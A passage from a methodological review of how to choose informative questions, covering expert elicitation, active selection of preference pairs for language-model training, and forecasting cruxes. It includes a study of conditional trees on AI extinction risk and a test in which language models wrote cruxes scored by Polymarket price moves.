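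Experts may also understand a question differently from how it was meant. Most would say that smoking causes heart attacks without considering whether the effect is direct or passes through other variables in the graph. The simulated expert in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) likewise says yes whenever a chain of arrows leads from one variable to the other. A correct answer about an indirect effect can therefore add a false direct arrow. An expert who knew only about direct effects produced graphs with fewer false arrows but found no more of the true ones.

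An expert's reliability may also depend on which questions the program chooses. EIG favours pairs that the data leave in doubt. A person who has learned from similar data may be unsure about the same pairs, but the simulated experts are no less reliable on them. Even when Bonilla and colleagues varied reliability from pair to pair, they assigned it at random, regardless of difficulty. If real experts are less reliable on the pairs that EIG favours, these tests overstate the gain from choosing questions this way, unless the response model predicts on which pairs the expert will be less reliable.

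The measure of success also simplifies by counting every wrong edge equally. An analyst may need the graph only to decide which variable to change, and some wrong edges don't affect that decision. A method that leaves more wrong edges could therefore still lead to a better decision. In *Targeted Causal Elicitation*, Ibrahim, John and colleagues choose questions for a particular decision of this kind, using a response model that includes the expert's possible biases.

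Finally, all of these tests treat every question as taking the same effort to answer. An expert may answer one question from memory and need an afternoon of research for the next. Kitson and Constantinou suggest that their program could pause while someone researches the answer or runs an experiment. In the protein test, 20 chosen questions did about as well as 40 random ones, so if each chosen question took the expert twice as long to answer as a random one, choosing them would save no time.

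## Tests with human experts and with preference data

People are harder to test than simulated experts because nobody can answer the same question afresh under two different rules for choosing questions. An experimenter can instead record a person's answers to every question once, then replay them in different orders. Since the answers stay the same, any difference in the result comes from the order. But a replay can't show whether people answer the chosen questions more slowly or less accurately in a live session.

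### Ten people and 824 words

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) ran a replay of this kind in *Knowledge elicitation via sequential probabilistic inference for high-dimensional prediction*. Their program learned to predict how many stars a customer gave a kitchen appliance from the words in the review. It had only 100 reviews to learn from, far too few for the 824 words and two-word phrases that might matter, so it asked people whether particular words were relevant to the rating.

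The response model was the same as for the inspector, with a single reliability r for every word. The program scored each question by how much the answer should change its predictions for the 100 reviews. This score is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG) described earlier, with the 100 reviews used in place of future cases.

Ten university students and researchers marked each of the 824 words as relevant, not relevant or uncertain. The program then requested up to 200 of a person's answers, one at a time, either in the order of its scores or at random. It assumed a reliability of 0.7. Daee and colleagues repeated this 40 times, each with a new random set of 100 reviews.

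The chosen order gave more accurate predictions than random order for all ten people. The difference was statistically significant after a single answer, even with a correction for testing at all 200 steps. After about 200 chosen questions, the program had gained most of the improvement available from all 824 answers. Only 39 of the words were relevant according to a model fitted to the full dataset, and the program tended to ask about these first. Two hundred random questions would include about nine of them. However, the answers reduced the squared error by at most 7 percent, since all the plotted values lie between 1.90 and 2.04.

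Daee and colleagues list how many questions it took to reach a given error with simulated experts, whose answers came from a model fitted to thousands of other reviews. Their second dataset consisted of restaurant reviews containing 465 different words.

| Reviews | Squared error to reach | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen appliances | 2.025 | 73 | 9 |
| Kitchen appliances | 2.000 | 152 | 19 |
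| Restaurants | 1.20 | 30 | 3 |
| Restaurants | 1.18 | 185 | 25 |
| Restaurants | 1.16 | 324 | 85 |

For kitchen appliances, choosing questions rather than asking them at random cut the number needed by a factor of eight. For restaurants, the factor fell from ten to about four as the target became harder, probably for the same reason as in the protein test: 324 random questions cover most of the list. To reach an error of 1.18, the program needed 25 chosen questions or, if it collected more reviews instead, 94 picked at random or 12 picked for how informative they were.

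Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*, used a similar approach to predict from genomic measurements how well cancer drugs will work for a patient. In a test on 51 samples of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, expert knowledge reduced the prediction error by only 8 percent, but choosing which questions to ask cut the expert's workload to less than 30 percent of what a naive approach required. The journal version, published in 2018, adds a second medical application and reports a workload about 11 percent of a baseline's.

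### Experts and novices against the clock

Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, timed an expert and a non-expert as they labeled morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, in texts to document a language. According to *Can a Neural Model Guide Fieldwork?* (2024), Palmer's fieldwork compared selecting examples in sequence, at random and by uncertainty sampling. A program could also suggest labels for the annotator to accept or correct.

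The expert did best with uncertainty sampling and gained little from the suggestions, while the non-expert did best with random selection and suggestions. A likely reason is that the examples a program is least sure about are often hard for people too. An expert can settle them, but a novice may take a long time and still get them wrong. The study had only one expert and one non-expert, so it can't separate the effect of expertise from other differences between them. Still, it is rare direct evidence that choosing questions without allowing for a person's reliability can be worse than choosing them at random.

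Many studies measure annotation effort in examples or words, which assumes that each takes equally long to annotate. Tomanek and Hahn (2010), in *Annotation Time Stamps*, measured the same kind of work in both tokens (words and punctuation marks) and time. Active learning beat random sampling on both measures, but by less when they counted time.

An analyst also cannot reliably estimate an expert's time from an item's length. Some earlier researchers had estimated effort from the number of brackets in a grammatical analysis or the length of a voicemail message. For translation, *Bucking the Trend* (2014) found that the time needed does not scale with the number of words. Its method asked for translations of only parts of sentences, and saved more time than the reduction in words would suggest. Counting words can therefore understate the benefit of choosing which questions to ask, as well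 as overstate it.

Choosing questions can save time even if each takes longer to answer, provided it reduces the number of questions enough. If each chosen question took three times as long as a random one, the eightfold reduction for kitchen appliances would still save time, but the twofold reduction in the protein test would not.

Experts also spend time waiting for the program to choose questions. *Rule Writing or Annotation* describes a live test in which seven computer-science graduate students marked simple noun phrases in sentences that a program selected. The program needed about three minutes to choose each batch of 50, which gave the students a rest. If they spent ten seconds on each sentence, the waits would lengthen the session by about a third. An analyst can avoid this by having the program choose the next batch while the expert works on the current one, but the program must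 then choose without the latest answers.

### Preference data for language models

Larger comparisons mostly use stored labels. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested several rules for choosing examples on language tasks. The rules helped in some cases, but the benefits did not carry over reliably from one model or task to another. In practice nobody can try several rules and keep the best, because each trial uses up labels. They also found that examples chosen by one model did not consistently beat random examples for training a different one. Their models predate today's large language models, but recent work on preference data has found similar difficulties.

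Preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with each pair labelled to show which response is better. A developer can use them to train a reward model, which scores responses, or to train a language model directly by a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Three studies compared choosing pairs by a rule with choosing them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from some rules and harm from others. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) found a consistent benefit.

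| | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Zhao and Jun |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they trained | Four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | An 8-billion-parameter language model, and separately a reward model | A simple reward model on top of a fixed language model |
| Source of the preferences | Three reward models and three GPT-5 models | One large language model | People, in a stored dataset |
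| Budget | 10,000 examples per task | One pair for each of about 60,000 prompts | Batches of 50 pairs |
| Runs per result | 3 | 1 in the main comparison | 50 |

Oh and colleagues had each language model produce several responses to every prompt. Their active rule picked the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses whose implicit scores from the model differed most. They measured success by the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before this training.

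Averaged over the 27 combinations of task, judge and model in their tables, the win rate was 70 percent with chosen pairs and 72 percent with random ones. Random selection did better in 17 of the 27, including all six with GPT-5 judges. The largest gap among those six was 85 percent for random pairs against 66 percent for chosen ones. Choosing pairs also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per round compared with 9. That is a large slowdown when a program supplies the labels, but a few minutes of computing might matter little compared with human annotators' time.

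A high win rate did not always mean a better model. In one case, the language model's responses got shorter until all 16 in a sample were empty, yet its win rate was above 70 percent. Oh and colleagues therefore also tested each model on seven standard benchmarks of general ability, and again neither way of selecting pairs was consistently better.

### Close calls and clear differences

Melikidze and colleagues had 30 language models of very different sizes respond to each prompt, and compared rules for picking which two responses to label. The table shows the average gap in quality between the two responses, on the judge's scale from 1 to 5. It also shows how much the resulting data improved a language model's average score on four benchmarks and a reward model's score on a separate benchmark. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

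| How the rule picks the pair | Quality gap | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that may each be the best (DTS) | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| A likely winner and its toughest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| A likely best and a likely worst (DRTS) | 2.8 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
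| Largest plausible difference (DeltaUCB) | 2.6 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 1.6 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For training the language model, the three rules that produced small gaps did worse than random selection, and the two active rules that selected for large gaps did more than twice as well. Those two rules gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs than random selection did with 60,000. InfoMax is the closest of these rules to expected information gain, because it selects comparisons that the reward model cannot yet predict. It was worst, or tied for worst, for the language model and did about as well as random selection for the reward model.

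DeltaQwen, in the last row, needs no labels because it assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters gives a better response than one with 0.6 billion. Yet it produced the largest gain for the language model. This suggests that the language model benefits mainly from the contrast between a good response and a bad one, and that the judge's opinion adds little when the contrast is obvious. The reward model needed varied comparisons, and DeltaQwen was much worse for it than random selection.

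Zhao and Jun had a different goal, which was to predict which response people prefer in every pair. Their program estimates the difference in quality between the two responses, m, together with a margin of error, D. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

$$D - |m|$$

which is how far the margin of error extends past zero. Suppose the estimate for one pair is 2 ± 1.5 and for another 0.1 ± 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear and its score is −0.5. The second pair scores 0.5, so the program asks about that one.

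Zhao and Jun prove that a rule that stops asking about each comparison once it is settled can save many questions. For example, suppose 19 of 20 unrelated comparisons have a true difference of 1 and the other has a difference of 0.1. The number of answers needed to settle a comparison grows roughly as one over the square of the difference. A rule that asks about all 20 equally often until the closest is settled needs a number of answers proportional to 20/0.1² = 2,000, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs a number proportional to 20 + 1/0.1² = 120. The proof assumes that repeated answers are independent, so it doesn't apply to an expert with persistent errors.

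On the stored human preferences, the rule predicted new choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but caught up, while a method that only reduced overall uncertainty started well and then stalled. The reward model trained with the rule was also better on average at picking the best of eight responses, according to scores from two larger reward models, although some differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun reported the sizes of these gains only in plots.

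The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they trained different things. A comparison between two closely matched responses is informative about people's preferences, which is what a program needs to predict them. DPO instead trains a language model to make one response more likely and the other less likely. If the two are about equally good, this does little to improve the model, and a wrong label harms it.

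This doesn't explain why the rule that Oh and colleagues tested, which also looked for large differences, failed to help. They attribute the failure to the candidates coming from the model being trained, which made even random pairs relevant and informative. The candidates probably also differed less in quality than responses from 30 different models, leaving the rule fewer large differences to find. In support of this, Melikidze and colleagues found that the gain shrank substantially when they used only the 15 largest models, but held up when they used the five largest and five smallest.

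### Where choosing goes wrong

The model scores the possible questions, so a poor starting model can cancel the benefit of choosing among them. In a simulation with 100 variables, Daee and colleagues varied the amount of data available before the first question. With fewer than ten data points, chosen questions did no better than random ones until the expert had answered 20 or 30. With 10 to 30 data points, chosen questions were better from the start. With more than 30, the error was much smaller after a few answers, whether the questions were chosen or random. Choosing therefore helped most when there were enough data to identify the uncertain variables but not enough to resolve the uncertainty about them.

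The score also works less well with large batches, because the program chooses the last question in a batch without knowing the answers to the others. The noun-phrase test and Zhao and Jun's study both used batches of 50, but neither varied the size, so the loss is unknown. Daee and colleagues simulated the extreme case, in which the program orders all the questions before receiving any answers. This still did better than a random order, but the error fell more slowly than when the program updated after every answer. The difference was larger when each answer was more informative.

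A rule can also use too many of its queries on hard questions. Zhao and Jun built an artificial problem with 60 easy comparisons and 40 hard ones, in which the hard ones were all closely related. The simulated answers were noisier on close comparisons, as a person's would be. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing the hard comparisons and learned little about the rest, so it settled far fewer comparisons than random selection did. Baldridge and Palmer's result suggests that even more queries are wasted when the person answering is a novice.

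Finally, chosen questions are an unrepresentative sample. InfoMax disproportionately selected responses from small, older language models, whose quality was erratic and therefore hard to predict. The better response in its pairs scored only 3.7 on average, compared with 4.5 for random pairs, so the language model learned from poor examples. The problem Lowell and colleagues found when training a second model is related, since examples that fill the gaps in one model may not suit another.

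The same distortion affects an analyst who wants to draw general conclusions. If the food-safety analyst asks about the five most doubtful suppliers and three turn out to be contaminated, this doesn't mean that 60 percent of all suppliers are. The inspector's accuracy on doubtful lines also doesn't show how accurate the inspector is on ordinary ones. The students in the noun-phrase test therefore finished by annotating randomly drawn sentences, to show how well they did on typical material. An analyst can likewise choose some of the questions at random.

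### What a fair random baseline requires

A fair test gives both rules the same starting data, the same list of questions and the same way of learning from the answers. The random rule should draw from the whole list, without repeats. If it draws from a shortlist of questions whose answers are uncertain, as in the causal-graph tests, it already benefits from some selection. Both rules should also get the same amount of expert time, including any time the expert spends waiting for the program.

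The rules also need equal tuning. Melikidze and colleagues tried several settings for each active rule and kept the best, while random selection had none to adjust. Keeping the best of several scores raises the result even if all the settings are equally good. Fixing the settings beforehand on a different dataset would be fairer. It would also be closer to practice, because an analyst with one expert and one budget can't rerun the session with better settings.

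Experiments need repeated runs because results vary by chance, for instance with the starting data and the order of training. If a model's win rate typically varies by three percentage points from run to run, the averages of three runs per rule must differ by about seven points to be statistically significant at the usual level. With 50 runs per rule, 1.2 points is enough. Many of the differences that Oh and colleagues report are smaller than seven points, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Using the same starting data for both rules in each run makes the comparison more sensitive, because differences between datasets cancel out. Replaying one person's answers in both orders similarly cancels out differences between people.

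An average can also hide a few very bad runs. In one of Oh and colleagues' tests, random selection lowered the scores for general ability by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs, while active selection left them unchanged. Those figures would fit one run losing 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent such collapses in fragile models. But the standard deviation exceeded ten points in only six of the 27 combinations under random selection and three under active selection, too few cases to show a difference between the two methods.

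Repeated runs also cast doubt on one of ActiveUltraFeedback's results, the advantage over random selection for the reward model. In its main comparison, ActiveUltraFeedback treats a difference of 0.008 in the language model's score, or 0.02 in the reward model's, as significant. When Melikidze and colleagues ran their two large-gap rules five times each, the standard deviations were 0.006 for the language model and 0.011 to 0.025 for the reward model. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is about 1.4 times as large, so that difference can exceed either threshold by chance. The language model's gains averaged 0.114 and 0.101 over the five runs, against 0.046 for a single run of random selection, a difference far larger than this variation. For the reward model, the five-run averages were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from random selection. The higher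 figures in the main comparison may come from separate tuning for reward models, but without repeated runs of both rules at those settings, the advantage over random selection is unproven.

Comparisons should also include simple rules other than random selection, because one of them may achieve most of the full method's gain over random selection. DeltaQwen outperformed every active rule for the language model without using any labels, and in Pourhabib's tests random choice within each topic usually did as well as the full method.

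## Choosing informative questions for forecasters

Some questions can't be settled for decades. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance that a coastal city will be abandoned by 2100 may not live to see whether it is. Forecasters therefore look for questions that will be settled sooner and whose answers would change the estimate, such as how far the sea will have risen by 2040. They call the distant question the ultimate question and the nearer ones cruxes. Nobody has time to forecast and follow every possible crux, so forecasters have to choose which ones to ask about.

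A forecaster can get the answer to a crux by asking an expert today whether the event will happen, or by waiting for the outcome. The expert may be wrong, just as the inspector may be, but the outcome is seldom in doubt if the question is worded well. Waiting removes the expert's error from the answer, but errors in judgment can still affect the choice of question, because someone has to estimate beforehand how likely each event is and how much it would change the ultimate estimate.

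### Value of information as a score

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, has a score for this purpose. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, call it the value of information (VOI). If U is the ultimate event and c is the crux, then

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\, D\big(P(U \mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\, D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

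where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability a is from an old one b:

$$D(a \,\|\, b) = a \log_2 \frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

A forecaster who is already nearly certain about U has little left to learn, so every crux gets a low score. To compare forecasters, McCaslin and colleagues divide by the most that anyone could learn, which is the entropy of U:

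$$\text{percentage of maximum} = 100 \times \frac{\text{VOI}}{H[P(U)]}$$

Suppose the forecaster who gives the city a 10 percent chance of being abandoned is considering two cruxes. One is whether an ice sheet will suddenly collapse by 2030, and the other is whether the sea level will pass a certain mark by 2040.

| | Ice sheet collapses | Sea passes the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 0.1% | 50% |
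| Chance of abandonment if it does | 90% | 15% |
| Chance of abandonment if it doesn't | 9.9% | 5% |
| VOI in bits | 0.0025 | 0.0209 |
| Percentage of maximum | 0.5% | 4.5% |

A collapse would change the estimate far more, but the question about it scores only about an eighth as much, because a collapse will almost certainly not happen and the forecaster would learn almost nothing from its absence.

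An unlikely crux can still score well if the ultimate event is even less likely. One forecaster in the institute's study gave a crux a 0.5 percent chance and said it would raise the probability of the ultimate event from 0.1 to 10 percent. The VOI is only 0.0029 bits, about the same as for the ice sheet, but this is 25 percent of the maximum. By this forecaster's numbers, there is a 0.05 percent chance that both the crux and the ultimate event happen, which is half the total probability of the ultimate event.

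Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CruxBench* that VOI is the mutual information between the crux and the ultimate event if the forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another. VOI is therefore the expected information gain (EIG) of a question whose answer is always right. An expert's opinion today provides less information. If an expert could say now, with 80 percent reliability, whether the sea will pass the mark, the answer would provide 0.0073 bits about the city, about a third of what the outcome would provide.

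People's probabilities are often inconsistent. Hickman and Agrawal (2025), in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, describe a forecaster who starts at 10 percent, thinks about a crux, and then gives answers that imply 13 percent. They leave the inconsistency in their formula because they reason that a crux that changed someone's mind must be informative. But this mixes the effect of thinking about the crux with the effect of learning its outcome. If the forecaster said 13 percent whether or not the crux happened, learning the outcome would be uninformative, yet the crux would still score 0.0067 bits. McCaslin and colleagues instead asked forecasters to revise inconsistent answers.

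### The conditional-trees study

A conditional tree is a diagram that leads from nearer events to an ultimate question, with a probability on each branch. McCaslin and colleagues used these trees to find cruxes for whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records).

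Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that were at least 10 percent likely by a date such as 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee then chose the best event, estimated the risk of extinction if it happened, and usually repeated the exercise for two later dates. The institute offered 1,000 dollars to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

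Staff then turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. One interviewee had proposed a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of an important part of life. The final version lists specific thresholds, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for a year.

Eight superforecasters helped narrow the list by spending about a minute judging each question. They later spent about 20 minutes rating each of the 13 remaining interview questions and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows some of the average scores.

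| Question | Source | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel or other basic activities, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, by mid-2027 | Website | 0.28% |
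| AI passes a particular Turing test, by 2030 | Website | 0.27% |
| AI buys goods and services by itself on a large scale, by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

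### How much the ratings can bear

The comparison was with popular questions, so it doesn't show how the method would do against random choice. People often choose questions because they find them interesting in themselves, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the websites were not trying to collect good indicators. A random baseline could have come from the 265 AI questions the researchers gathered from such websites, or from their own 75. Two of the 13 interview questions were picked at random from those that had done badly in the quick round, and they scored 0.02 and 0.26 percent, no better than the best popular questions. But two others that the researchers restored after eliminating them in the quick round scored 0.68 and 6.34 percent, so it is unclear how a random draw from the 75 would have done.

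With so few raters, one person can decide a ranking. The question about AI shutting people out of basic activities averaged 3.55 percent because one forecaster's answers resulted in a score of 25 percent. Without that score, the average would be about 0.5 percent, still higher than any popular question's score. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant.

The ratings were also unstable. For questions resolving by 2030, scores from the quick round barely correlated (0.03) with those from the longer round two months later. The forecaster who gave the 25 percent answer had given the same question 1.8 percent in the quick round. Every rater scored the question about deep-learning revenue zero in the quick round, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the longer one. For questions with later dates the correlation was 0.99, but much of this probably reflects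 one person's very high scores for the question about a million deaths. A minute may be too short for such judgements, or the 20-minute ratings may be unreliable too, but nobody repeated them to check.

Different people also find different questions informative. Eleven experts worried about AI rated some of the same questions, with four to six answering each. Their average probability of extinction was about 17 percent, against 0.25 percent for the superforecasters. The experts' top question was whether the world would still lack an advanced AI system with good evidence of alignment in 2070. It scored 14.7 percent with them and 0.37 percent with the superforecasters. The experts also ranked a popular question, about AI matching human intelligence by 2040, third out of 13. The advantage of the interview questions may depend on who rates them.

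Even the direction of an update can depend on the details. The experts thought extinction would be about twice as likely if AI had shut people out of basic activities. A reader objected that such a warning might lower the risk by prompting governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that people in another of its studies, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, had expected incidents in which AI killed many people to have that effect. That study brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The institute has a separate score for such disagreements, the value of discrimination, which measures how much a crux should bring two forecasters closer together.

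Scoring cruxes one by one also ignores overlap between them, just as it does for questions about suppliers who share a well. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of outcomes for four high-scoring cruxes. On average, the estimates from the seven who answered implied that extinction would be 10.7 times as likely if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did.

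### Predicted and actual updates

All these scores depend on forecasters' predictions of what they would think after an event, and those predictions may be wrong. When the event comes, forecasters may explain it away, or it may happen in a way they had not imagined. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the same forecasters again once the 2030 questions have resolved, and comparing their new estimates with the ones they predicted. This has not been done yet. A few of the 75 questions had deadlines in 2026 or 2027, so a small early test may be possible, although it would have to rely on one-minute forecasts.

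Some estimates have already moved for other reasons. Between July 2023 and the survey of combinations in early 2024, one superforecaster's probability of extinction rose from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another's from 1 to 4.2 percent, while five did not change theirs. The middle half of the superforecasters' ratings of the 2030 interview questions implied that a crux would multiply the risk by 1 to 1.5 if it happened. Two people therefore made larger changes than most of those they had predicted, years before the cruxes' deadlines. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise of thinking through the combinations may have caused the changes.

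Arguments can change people's views less than one might expect. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. Events may be more persuasive than arguments, but this result is a reason to test predicted updates before relying on them.

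Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now provides a public record for such a test. It lets anyone forecast the ultimate question, four of the cruxes, and the ultimate question conditional on each crux. Researchers could later compare these conditional forecasts with the same people's forecasts after a crux resolves.

### Measuring updates in a market

Dai and colleagues measure how far prices move on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, instead of relying on self-predicted updates. The price of a bet that pays one dollar if an event happens is roughly the market's probability of that event. They took 293 questions that had already resolved and asked eight language models to write one crux for each, which had to resolve within a window of at most 30 days. The models could read up to ten news articles from before the window but could not search the web. Another language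 model then determined whether and when each crux had resolved.

The score for a crux is D(p′ ‖ p), where p is the average price over the 24 hours before it resolved and p′ is the average over the 24 hours after. The average score over many cruxes estimates their average VOI, provided that the resolutions caused the price changes and that prices don't drift in a predictable direction. A single score isn't the VOI of its crux, because only one of the crux's two possible outcomes happens. Dai and colleagues checked for drift by grouping the cruxes by starting price. In every group, the average price afterwards was within about one percentage point of the average before.

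| Source of the crux | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 |
| The best moment in the window, in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than a random moment, and the tests did not correct for comparing eight models. The random baseline is a randomly chosen time rather than a question, so it measures how much prices move anyway. That movement would account for over 40 percent of the best model's score. The best moment in hindsight is an unrealistic target, because many large price changes come from surprises that no question could have anticipated. Newer models may do better, but their training data might contain the outcomes of the past events used in the test, so Dai and colleagues could not easily include them.

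The wording of a crux made a large difference to its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, one market traded on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The police arrested two people on October 25, and the market's probability rose from about 24 to 43 percent. Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when the price already reflected the arrests.

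The scores are somewhat related to how useful the cruxes are. Dai and colleagues gave three other language models a crux and its outcome, and asked them to forecast the original question. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, their average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from all eight models reduced the error, but those from GPT-5.4 helped only modestly despite their high score. Many of its high-scoring cruxes concerned announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without being strong evidence about the final outcome. Unrelated news on the same day can also change prices.

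In a very small test at a 2023 forecasting event, Hickman and Agrawal had half the participants write cruxes for hard questions and the other half score them by making forecasts. Cruxes from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than those written by people, and the judges did not know which were which. The test again relied on predicted updates.

The market test measures actual updates, but it can't show whether forecasters predict their own updates correctly, because nobody stated in advance how far each crux would move the price. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters for their conditional probabilities on market questions that resolve within weeks, then asking again after each crux resolves. McCaslin and colleagues likewise recommend trying conditional trees on topics where the answers come sooner. The institute has already run one such experiment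 on baseball games.
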